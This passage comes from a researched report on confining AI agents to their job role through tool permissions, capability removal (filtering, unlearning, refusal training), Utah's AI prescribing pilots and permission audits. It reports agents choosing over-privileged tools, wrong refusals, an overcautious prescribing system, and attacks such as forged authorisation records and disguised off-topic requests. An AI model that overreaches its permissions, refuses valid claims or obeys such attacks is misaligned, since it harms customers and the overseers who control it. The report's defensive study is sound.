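where $c_i$ is the cost of each step, usually 1, and $r_i$ is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. With $\lambda = 2$, a single high-risk step scores $1 + 2 \times 4 = 9$, so the software prefers a path of three low-risk steps, which scores 3. This gives it a way to choose between substitutes, provided that the risk labels are sensible.

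Iyer and Babu tested the method with 240 attacks and a simulated agent that obeyed every malicious instruction it could. The attacks always succeeded when all the tools were visible, succeeded 25% of the time when the software considered only the path, and never succeeded with the authorisation condition. The agent still completed all the legitimate tasks. Seven real models were tested with only the last two methods, and they also took the risky action in 25% of attacks with the path alone and in none with the authorisation condition.

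The zero is less impressive than it looks, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The 25% also follows from the test's design, because the researchers built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 attacked tasks. They acknowledge this and haven't yet tried the method on anyone else's benchmark. Their most useful result is that the attack success rate returned to 25% when an attack could forge the authorisation in the agent's records. This is another reason for the retailer to take its evidence of damage from the courier.

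Declaring dependencies preserves checks that a removal experiment might discard. If the retailer declares that a refund requires confirmation from the delivery records, the software will show the delivery tool first, even though the agent could issue the refund without it. But a person has to write the declarations, and a mistake can hide a tool the agent needs or expose one it doesn't. The retailer could use removal experiments to look for such mistakes. If its agent kept completing a task without a tool that the declarations call essential, someone should find out whether the declaration is wrong or the agent is skipping a check.

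### How close this comes to the legal test

US courts consider whether a position would fundamentally change without a disputed function, and PRISM compares an agent's work with and without a tool. Both test whether something is essential or merely customary by considering what happens when it is removed. The experiment has an advantage because it can repeat the comparison hundreds of times, while a judge has to imagine the changed job from testimony.

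But PRISM removes tools, whereas courts remove functions. The operations assistant still found and reported the failed release after it lost its terminal, so in legal terms the experiment had changed the manner in which it worked but not its function. Removal experiments are therefore suited to choosing tools once the retailer has settled the functions.

The experiments can also help set limits on how a tool is used. PRISM either grants a tool or withholds it, so it can't find a limit such as a $50 cap on refunds. The retailer could instead offer one tool for refunds up to $50 and another for refunds of any size, then remove the broader one. The tests would measure how many complaints the agent could still resolve, but the retailer would have to decide how much money to risk.

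PRISM can't determine which tasks belong to the role, because it starts from a list of tasks. If the retailer copied all of O\*NET's tasks for customer service representatives into the tests, the results would show that the agent needs a tool for charging customers' cards, even though none of the retailer's clerks has permission to charge them. The retailer therefore has to settle the list of tasks before it runs any tests.

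Even with a fixed list of tasks, someone has to decide what counts as completing each one. One of the alternative roles PRISM produced for the operations assistant could comment on existing bug reports but not create new ones. That seems inconsistent with the earlier result, in which removing the tool for creating reports cut success to 0.08. Whether a comment is enough depends on how the team handles bugs, so an administrator had to choose the role that suited the team's practice.

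The retailer would face the same choice over the customer who wants $180 back for a broken coffee machine. If success means paying the customer, the experiment will show that the agent needs permission to issue large refunds. If success means sending a supervisor the order number and the evidence, the agent can succeed without any refund permission.

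## Removing abilities from the model itself

If a supervisor pays every refund, the retailer's agent doesn't need the refund tool, but removing the tool doesn't change the underlying model. An agent without a chemistry database may still be able to answer chemistry questions. If a customer asked it how to make a poison, it could send the answer using the email permission it needs for its ordinary work.

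Removing the knowledge would close that gap. It would require a way to remove an ability without damaging the rest of the model, and a job definition that shows which abilities a service agent should lack. Researchers have made more progress on removing abilities than on choosing which ones to remove.

### Leaving material out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a language model ignorant of a subject is to remove that subject from its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They had a language model compile a list of technical terms, then dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. For the final phase, they also tried a less strict version, which used a small classifier to check the flagged documents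 and restored those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a strict version of a test about the missing subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining, over ten times more than safeguards that developers add to a finished model. Retraining on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly wore away one of those added safeguards. A firm like the retailer might therefore accidentally undo such a safeguard by adapting a purchased model to its own documents.

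The filtered models still did well when the test included a passage containing the answer. An agent with web search could therefore look up and use knowledge that its model lacks.

This is partly an advantage for agents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could put the missing knowledge in a database and open it only to trusted users. Withholding a chemistry database from an ordinary model changes little, but a filtered model would depend on it for most of its chemistry, so the provider could largely control that ability by granting or denying permission to use the database.

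A filter also has to leave neighbouring subjects intact. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine and keep biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing something dangerous. Their classifier marked individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article about growing lettuce might lose its remark about food poisoning and keep the rest. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At that size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match a model trained with whole documents removed. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than normal on biology, and no worse than normal on other subjects.

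A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still write about it. One of the filtered models wrote, fluently but wrongly, that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. An agent with no medical knowledge might similarly invent advice for a customer who had scalded her hand with a faulty kettle.

Rathi and Radford found that training could prevent much of this. After the same training in refusing health questions, their best filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered one, and it refused ordinary requests about as often. They think the filtered model learns to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. That would also explain why the filtered models were bad at telling apart two subjects that were both missing from their training data, such as neurology and infectious disease. A deployer probably couldn't train such a model to discuss one of them and decline the other.

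### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires training the model from scratch. Unlearning trains a finished model a little further, so that it does badly on examples of the unwanted ability and stays the same on everything else. This takes much less compute, but *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result can be superficial.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method could do better if judged only by behaviour. Yet the bilingual model later relearned Korean much faster than the English model learned it, so some of the Korean must have survived in its parameters. The same thing happened with a model that had apparently lost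 multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues then trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate one that had unlearned Korean. Developers often use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper models. The new model learned English but not the hidden remnants of Korean, because it copied only the old model's outputs. In some tests, it learned the missing ability almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

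Training a new model costs a lot, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the unlearned model and $N$ for random noise, the repair starts from

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ only noise is left. The damaged model then imitates the undamaged one until it has regained the wanted abilities. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removal last longer and the repair cost more. At the strongest setting, the removal held up as well as perfect filtering and took 60–80% of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

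The method worked less well on a real model. Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The removal lasted longer than with ordinary unlearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a broad exam of general knowledge. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A developer that already plans to distil a model could unlearn first at little extra cost. This might suit the small, cheap models that a retailer would want for customer service.

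### Training a narrow model

A developer could also build a model that learns only what the job needs. This is the closest equivalent to refusing access by default, because nobody has to list the abilities to remove. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines two reasons why building such a model is hard.

A narrow skill may depend on broad training. In an artificial task used by Michaud and colleagues, a network sees a row of ones and zeros and has to decide whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. Four easy versions use four positions each, and a hard version uses all 16. When they trained 40 networks on all five versions, 27 learned the hard one. When they trained 40 on the hard version alone, none did. A network probably learns the four easy answers first and then combines them. Similarly, a model might learn to judge a damage claim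 only after reading a lot of unrelated text. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad range of text.

The other reason is that a general model doesn't keep each skill in a separate place. A developer can try to cut such a model down by pruning, which has three steps:

1. Switch off each component in turn and measure how much worse the model does on the wanted task.
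2. Delete the components that matter least.
3. Train the remainder briefly to repair the damage.

In the artificial networks, pruning often left some of an unwanted skill behind because it shared components with the wanted one. Training the networks with a penalty that pushed the wanted skill into fewer components before pruning them solved this problem.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model to specialise it in predicting Python code. After enough repair, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the least important ones, so the model doesn't seem to have a distinct set of Python components. Pruning still needed less data to produce a good small model than training a new one did. But they didn't measure whether the pruned model had lost its abilities in other subjects, so the result is evidence that pruning is efficient,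 not that it makes a model safer.

How capable narrow models can be depends on why general models are capable. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is a large collection of separate routines, a developer should be able to transfer the ones a service clerk needs to a narrow model and leave out the rest. If its competence comes from a single general method, an equally capable narrow model may be hard to build. At present the best systems in any field are general ones, which fits either explanation.

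### Training a model to decline other work

Training a model not to use abilities outside its role is easier than removing them. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained models on about 2,000 permitted requests with normal answers and about 2,000 other requests with the answer "I cannot answer that." They compared this with telling the model what its job was, and with circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of unwanted requests.

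Instructing the model worked least well. In one test that permitted several kinds of classification and writing, instructed models refused 42% of requests whose types were missing from the training examples, while circuit-broken models refused 79%. Both also refused about a tenth of the permitted requests. Ordinary training on examples worked best when the unwanted examples were varied, so the retailer would need to collect many kinds of request that its agent should refuse.

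Developers often define an agent's role only in its instructions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 21 agents, including a human-resources helper and a medical scheduler. Each agent had a written list of what it should and shouldn't do. The researchers asked the agents harmless, off-topic exam questions, first plainly and then reworded to look like part of the agent's job.

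| Model | Accepts its own work | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already did well. The weaker ones also got worse after a single lapse. Llama's human-resources helper refused almost all plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53% after it had accepted one disguised question. Lei and colleagues found that adding a reminder of the instructions after each message raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, but also cut the share of legitimate work that Gemma 3 accepted from 74% to 37%.

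The role can also belong to the person asking. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes training one shared model to answer or refuse according to the user's position, so that a chief executive and a researcher may get different replies to the same question. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow rules about which database tables and columns each role may see. Checking the model's query against the rules in a separate step let fewer forbidden queries through. Training the model on the rules gave a better balance between refusing forbidden queries and answering permitted ones correctly.

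The retailer has little reason to rely on either for its order database, because the database can enforce such rules itself. Refusal training is more useful where no system can check the output. For example, the retailer might not want its agent to give legal advice, but permissions can't block a legal opinion and allow an apology when both are emails to the same customer. A model that always refuses still has the ability, so a developer who wants to remove it has to use one of the other methods.

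### What a cognitive profile of the job can rule out

Whichever method a developer uses, someone has to decide which abilities to remove. O\*NET's skills taxonomy is a poor guide because, as Prunty and colleagues object, it leaves out abilities that nearly all adults share, such as remembering the start of a conversation or understanding that a parcel still exists when it is out of sight. It isn't safe to assume that an AI model has these abilities.

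In their method, published in August 2026, people who do the work therefore weigh 18 basic capacities, such as language, planning and working memory. Each employee chose the five activities that mattered most in their role. For each activity, they imagined building a "robot helper", picked the five capacities it would need most, and divided 100 points among them. An activity's requirement profile is the average number of points given to each capacity, counting zero when a person didn't pick it.

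To compare a profile with an AI system, Prunty and colleagues estimate the system's level $\theta_k$ in each capacity from its results on existing tests. They turn the points into weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, and calculate the system's suitability as

$$S = \prod_k \theta_k^{\,w_k}$$

Suppose an activity depends equally on language and planning, and a model has a level of 16 in one and 4 in the other. The model's suitability for the activity is $\sqrt{16 \times 4} = 8$. If the weight for spatial reasoning is zero, the score stays at 8 whatever the model's spatial reasoning level, since any positive number to the power of zero is 1.

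The profile doesn't show that a developer could remove spatial reasoning from this model without hurting its performance. Each employee could pick only five capacities per activity, so the other 13 got zero points from that person even if the work used all of them. Employees rarely chose object permanence or metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), and Prunty and colleagues suspect that people don't notice using them. The points also measure how important a capacity is, not the level of it that the work demands. Finally, they describe how people do the work, and a model may get the same result in another way. For example, a human programmer relies heavily on planning, where a model may rely more on patterns it has seen before.

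The high weights are more useful than the low ones because they show what a developer must not damage. Planning, language and three kinds of memory received the most points in almost every activity. The profiles of the six occupational domains had an average pairwise correlation of 0.63 and differed mostly in secondary capacities. Warehouse staff gave more points to spatial reasoning, and staff in hospitality, sales and client care gave more to understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. The retailer could build a profile from its own clerks' answers. After a developer removed a subject from the model, the retailer could check that the heavily weighted capacities were as good as before.

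### What a service agent could do without

A requirement profile doesn't list specialist knowledge, so the retailer would have to go back to its task list to see which subjects its clerks need to know. None of their tasks involves virology, nuclear physics or breaking into computer networks. These subjects are the best candidates for removal, because the knowledge could do serious harm and much of the writing on them is in a specialist literature that a filter can find.

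Subjects closer to the agent's work are harder to remove without also removing knowledge it needs. A kettle shop's agent needs some chemistry to tell a customer whether she can descale her kettle with vinegar. Removing everything about attacks on databases might also remove some of the programming knowledge that the agent uses in its sandbox to split a refund.

The choice of what to remove can matter as much as the method of removing it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a filter that drops only biology articles with a stricter one that also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science. The stricter filter should catch more of the biology scattered through those subjects, but a model trained that way would presumably know less about everyday chemistry, such as how vinegar dissolves limescale.

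The agent needs reading, planning and persuasion for nearly every task. It has to persuade an angry customer to wait for the courier's report, and could use the same skill to talk her out of a valid claim. It needs planning to trace a lost parcel, and could also use it to plan a fraud. There is also no specific kind of text to filter out of the training data, since models can learn persuasion from novels, advertisements, product reviews and letters of apology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls such abilities entangled and warns that perhaps no method can separate them cleanly. The retailer therefore has to limit what the agent can do with these abilities, for example by letting it write only to the customer whose complaint it is handling.

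A job definition gives little help in choosing what knowledge to remove, because the list would be much the same for most occupations. Service clerks don't use virology, but neither do accountants, gardeners or bus drivers. How much harm the knowledge could do is a better guide. The job definition can help identify exceptions, such as a vaccine researcher whose agent needs the virology that everybody else's should lack.

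### One model per role or one model for all

Even a good list of abilities for each role would be expensive to apply. With data filtering, each set of abilities requires its own training run, so a firm with 200 roles might need 200 models. It would also have to keep them all running, including the ones hardly anyone used.

Roland and colleagues developed a way to get several sets of abilities from a single training run. They add a small module to each layer of the model for every subject that a deployer might want to switch off. When the training text is about virology, for example, the virology modules always learn from it, but the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the modules, and switching them off removes that knowledge while leaving the rest in place.

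Roland and colleagues measure what remains with a compute ratio, the fraction of a normal model's training compute that would give the same performance on a subject. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. In a test on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on one whose module was off. A model that had never seen the second topic still scored 0.65 on it. They suspect that small models owe most of their skill in any subject to general language, which no filter removes. The gap between topics with modules on and off widened as they increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

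The researchers ran a more realistic test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modular model performed about as well as five separately filtered models, which together took five times as much computing to train. Its removals also lasted better than those made by unlearning. Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, so one model offers $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The modular model also handled incomplete labels much better than filtering did. When the researchers labelled only half of the training text, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering, where the model learned from unlabelled virology text along with everything else.

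An alternative that seems to need fewer resources is to train one general model and add a small set of extra parameters for each subject, called an adapter. This worked about as well with one adapter active, but performance generally fell when Roland and colleagues combined several. *Permit* (2026) also argues that separate adapters are hard to scale to the detailed, layered permissions that organisations use.

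Nobody has shown that modules work in models as large as those firms now deploy. Roland and colleagues also judged their models by how well they predicted text, and don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

Permissions are much easier to vary. The retailer can give 200 roles different permissions on the same model and change one of them in minutes. It can also limit a refund to $50, which filtering can't do. The developer has to do the work of removing an ability, and must decide before training which subjects customers might want to switch off, without being able to foresee every customer's roles.

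Modules and permissions would work best together. A developer would offer a few modules for dangerous subjects, and the retailer would handle everything else through permissions. Each module's on/off switch would be another permission setting, which the agent must not be able to change. The retailer could choose the settings by repeating Luo and colleagues' removal experiments with modules in place of tools. If the agent resolves last year's complaints equally well with the cybersecurity module off, the retailer can leave that module off.

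## Auditing an agent against its role

Anyone who sets an agent's permissions, or chooses a model with some of its knowledge missing, is predicting what the work will involve. The prediction may be wrong from the start, or the work may change. An audit checks the prediction against what the agent did. Utah has begun to do this in medicine, where a few companies' AI systems renew or write prescriptions within published limits and doctors check the results.

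### What Utah's systems may prescribe

Utah normally leaves prescribing to licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The exemption lasts up to 12 months, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the office can extend it twice.

Doctronic, the first of these systems, renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes the steps. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system looks up the latest version of the prescription and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes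 the case to a physician.

TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reported that Legion Health's system does similar work with psychiatric drugs under an agreement from mid-March 2026. Nolla Health's system goes further by assessing acne from photographs of the patient's face and starting a new treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that its price starts at $4.99 a month.

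| System | May do | May not do | Must stop or pass to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew drugs from a list that began with 192 | Start a drug, change a dose, renew controlled substances | Conflicting information, complex cases |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants | The same, plus benzodiazepines and antipsychotics | Signs of suicidality or mania, severe side effects, pregnancy |
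| Nolla Health | Prescribe acne treatments that go on the skin | Prescribe tablets or controlled substances | Severe acne, patients under 18, pregnancy, breastfeeding |

Patients can also ask for a human at any point. Two more pilots, for refills and pelvic floor therapy, hadn't started when ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) appeared in October.

Utah's agreements set a maximum scope, unlike the job definitions that courts and labour statisticians use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its exemption for any service missing from the attached proposal. Part of an audit is therefore easy, because anyone can check a prescription against the list of drugs, but it is much harder to check whether a listed drug was right for the patient.

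If a system makes a mistake, the company is responsible and the patient can still sue. The company must buy insurance against malpractice claims involving AI or cover them itself, and its terms of service can't disclaim liability for medical harm. Each prescription also carries a licensed physician's name, but the risk to that physician is less clear. The office describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched". Yet in Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician doesn't deal with the patient directly.

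Utah also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

The early results from Doctronic are encouraging but limited. After about three months, the office's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated every disagreement between its system and its clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk or lower. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides add that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other, and that it was generally overcautious.

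In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That is a good reason to think patients were safe, but it also means that the lack of serious incidents is evidence of how the system and a physician perform together, and little evidence of how the system performs alone.

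### What a clean record proves

Nolla's system must go through three stages of decreasing physician oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. The system then issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

Suppose the reviewers find no errors in $n$ cases. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

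$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This gives about 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. A perfect first stage therefore can't rule out one wrong prescription in every 40.

Even these figures assume that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the upper bound on the error rate after 500 cases with no detected errors is about 1.2%. A physician who reads the system's recommendation before forming her own view could easily miss some errors.

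The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that later patients resemble earlier ones. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so a system that misjudges acne on one skin tone may misjudge it on every patient with that skin tone, and the first 100 patients may include none with it. The system also has to stay the same, so if Nolla replaced the underlying model after 400 cases, the count ought to start again.

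Utah has already had to account for differences between cases. Doctronic could originally leave its first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately. If only ten of the original 250 had been for heart drugs, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would have been 26%, even with no errors.

Reviewers sometimes disagree with these systems. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Legion's system needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Four disagreements in the first 250 would pass, although the upper bound on the true disagreement rate would then be about 3.6%. Two doctors may reasonably differ, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Grading each disagreement by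 risk, as Doctronic does, is therefore more informative than counting them.

Sampling often misses rare errors. If a system wrote 2,000 prescriptions in a month and two were dangerous, a random 10% sample would include at least one of them 19% of the time. Utah therefore also relies on reports of harm. If a severe adverse event occurs in a pilot like Nolla's, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

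Published accounts of Nolla's stages differ. In *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, Sunil (2026) writes that the second stage covers the first 500 prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that it covers 500 patients, apparently in addition to the first 100, which would lower the final bound to 0.5%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter scheme for this type of pilot. Two physicians approve each early prescription, and the system moves on only after at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions across hundreds of cases. The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. An auditor would first have to establish which version the company must follow.

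The online retailer could introduce its agent's refunds the same way. A supervisor would approve the first 100, review the next 400 after they were issued, and then read a sample of the rest. Since a wrong refund costs at most $50, the retailer can accept weaker evidence than Utah can.

### Granted, used and needed

Reviewing the agent's decisions doesn't reveal permissions it holds but shouldn't. To find those, the retailer needs three lists: the permissions it has granted, from its system settings; the permissions the agent has used, from the logs; and the permissions the work needs, from the role definition.

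Suppose the retailer's agent has been working for six months. During that time, somebody widened its access to orders while fixing a fault, and somebody else let it export the customer list for a mailing that never happened. Seven of the permissions in an audit might look like this:

| Permission | Granted | Used | Needed | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
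| Freeze an account | Yes | No | Yes | Keep and test |
| Export the customer list | Yes | No | No | Withdraw |
| Read every customer's orders | Yes | Yes | No | Narrow to this customer's |
| Read the delivery address on a gift order | No | No | Yes | Grant for that order |
| Book a courier collection | No | Yes | Yes | Close the route, then grant |
| Refund to a new card | No | Yes | No | Treat as a security incident |

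The agent holds four permissions. It has used two of them and needs two, but only the refund permission is both used and needed. A report that the agent uses half its permissions would therefore be true but nearly useless, because it would not show that the agent has used a permission it doesn't need.

The agent hasn't frozen an account because no thief has tried to order through one since the agent started work. Like the firefighter's rescues, this duty is rare but essential. If the retailer automatically removed any permission that went unused for 90 days, it would remove this one, and the agent couldn't freeze the account during the next theft. A better check is to stage a theft on a dummy account every few months and see whether the agent freezes it.

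The agent needs only the current customer's orders to handle each case. Access to every customer's orders looks essential in the logs because the agent uses it all day. The retailer can confirm that the narrower access is enough with a removal experiment, in which it limits the agent to the current customer's orders and checks whether the agent can still do its work.

An audit that covers only completed work can't detect a permission the agent needs but lacks. The address on gift orders, for example, appears neither in the settings nor among the successful actions. The retailer will find this gap only by reviewing what the system refused and what the agent passed to a supervisor.

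An agent can sometimes use a permission that the retailer never granted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* distinguishes the permissions that an organisation has issued from everything that an agent can actually bring about. The two can differ because a tool may contain its own password or keep an old access token. If the courier tool logs in as a human clerk, for instance, the agent can book collections under her name. Booking collections is legitimate work, so the retailer should grant that permission properly and remove the clerk's login. If a tool lets the agent send refunds to new cards, which nobody needs it to do, the retailer should close that route at once and check every refund that went through it.

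### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Agents often use permissions that they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that, in a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less powerful one would have been enough. Usage logs partly record such habits, which is another reason not to base permissions on them.

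One likely reason is that an agent can't see how much authority each option involves. The paper proposes to show it. The agent would start with a small baseline of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within an outer limit set by its owner. Some combinations would stay forbidden at any price. Each loan would use up a budget, which refills over time, at a rate per minute of

$$s \sum_g h_g w_g$$

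Here $w_g$ is the power of each borrowed permission (for example, 1 for reading and 3 for writing), and $h_g$ rises if the agent keeps asking. The multiplier $s = 1/(1-\phi)$ grows as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, where $\phi$ is the fraction of the combination it already has.

In the paper's example, a coding agent has to repair a program that won't build. The forbidden combination has three parts: text from strangers, private data, and a way to change or send something outside. The agent has already read text from strangers, so $\phi = 1/3$ and $s = 1.5$. Reading the code therefore uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the public project adds a second part, so $s$ rises to 3, and reading and writing together use $3 \times (1+3) = 12$.

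An agent that reads for six minutes and then reads and writes for six more uses 93 units, because the second request raises the later rate to 14. An agent that borrows both permissions at the start and holds them for 20 minutes uses 240. The plan with less authority also uses fewer units, and the agent can see this before it chooses.

Nobody has yet tested whether agents respond to such prices. Agents might ignore the prices, or do the task badly to save units. The example's forbidden combination wouldn't suit the retailer, whose agent needs all three parts to handle an ordinary refund.

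The proposal includes a regular review that would help with the audit. The owner gets suggestions to add a permission to the baseline if the agent has borrowed it in enough recent tasks, and to remove a baseline permission if it goes unused. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use is evidence that the work needs a permission but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

Freezing accounts would fit this scheme well, because the agent wouldn't hold the permission between thefts but could borrow it in seconds. But the retailer should exempt freezes from the budget, since an attacker could otherwise trick the agent into using up the budget before the theft begins.

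### What the audit should record

An agent can have high overall accuracy even when many of its refusals are wrong. Suppose it approves 90 of 100 requests, all correctly, and refuses ten, five of them wrongly. Its decisions agree with a reviewer's 95% of the time, but half of its refusals are mistakes. Doctronic's monthly reports must therefore list physicians' agreement with denials separately from their agreement with approvals. The retailer should do the same and have a supervisor read a sample of refused claims, especially since a wrongly refused customer may give up.

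The record of escalations should include who asked for each one, why, and what the person who handled it decided. In its second stage, Doctronic has to report how often patients ask for a human and, separately, how often pharmacists do. Utah tells companies to treat an escalation as the system working correctly, and the office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. The retailer likewise should not reward the agent's team for a low escalation rate.

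A supervisor's approvals also need checking. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. If the retailer's supervisor approves nearly every request, the agent's limit may be too low, or she may have stopped reading them. The retailer could find out which by occasionally adding a request she should refuse.

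Drift in duties is harder to notice, because an agent can take on new work without any new permission. To detect it, the retailer can sort each month's cases by task and compare the shares. If $a_i$ is the share of task $i$ when the retailer defined the role and $b_i$ is its share now, the proportion of the work that has moved is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

Suppose the agent began with 60% delivery questions, 30% refunds and 10% product questions. Six months later the shares are 45%, 25% and 10%, and the other 20% is advice on repairing kettles. The formula gives 20%. The agent's permissions allowed every one of the repair emails, but nobody decided that it should tell customers how to open an electrical appliance. The owner of the role must either add repair advice to the agent's duties, with whatever checks it needs, or stop the agent from giving it.

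The audit records should also include every version of the role definition, with the date, reason and approver of each change. Utah has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. A reviewer who checked a flecainide renewal from before the removal against the current list would wrongly record a breach. Nolla's agreement requires all parties to sign such changes, whereas Doctronic's original agreement let the office's director amend the company's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division.

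### Who should own the role definition

In Utah, the company proposes the role, outside clinicians comment on it, and the office and the licensing division must approve it. The company then monitors its own system, but the state verifies the main figures. The medical board, whose members know most about prescribing, only advises, so the state could turn down 11 of its 14 members. The board has since set up a working group that comments on proposals before approval.

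At the retailer, the head of customer service is probably the best owner for the role, because she knows what the clerks do and is accountable for the refunds. The team that builds the agent shouldn't own the role, because it can make the agent look more successful by widening the role. The security team should be able to veto dangerous combinations of permissions, a division of work that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also recommends. Someone other than the owner should do the audit, since she would otherwise be reviewing her own decisions.

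The retailer could also copy Utah's time limit and set the end date in its register of agents at one year. The owner would then have to review the role before renewing it.

### Harm within the role

One objection to auditing agents by role is that they can do a lot of damage without exceeding their permissions, as with the undeserved $38 refund. Doctronic's system can also renew a drug on its list for a patient who should no longer take it. An audit that only compared permissions with duties would miss both errors.

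Under Utah's approach, physicians review the quality of permitted decisions. Doctronic's physicians have to judge whether each renewal was appropriate, whether the system took an accurate medical history and whether it checked properly for drug interactions. A supervisor at the retailer could similarly check whether the photo and the courier's report support a refund. Such reviews take time, but the role limits what the reviewer has to know. For example, a physician who audits Nolla's system has to judge only a few acne treatments rather than all of dermatology.

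Some harm is visible only when many actions are added together. If the retailer's agent handles 2,000 cases a day and a fraudster discovers a story that always works, the agent could pay out $100,000 in a day without a single refund over $50. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names the lack of limits on such totals as one of the two main gaps in current systems. The retailer could cap the total refunded each day and have the payment system alert a supervisor when refunds are well above normal. A cap would also block honest claims after a bad batch of kettles, so the supervisor must be able to raise it quickly.

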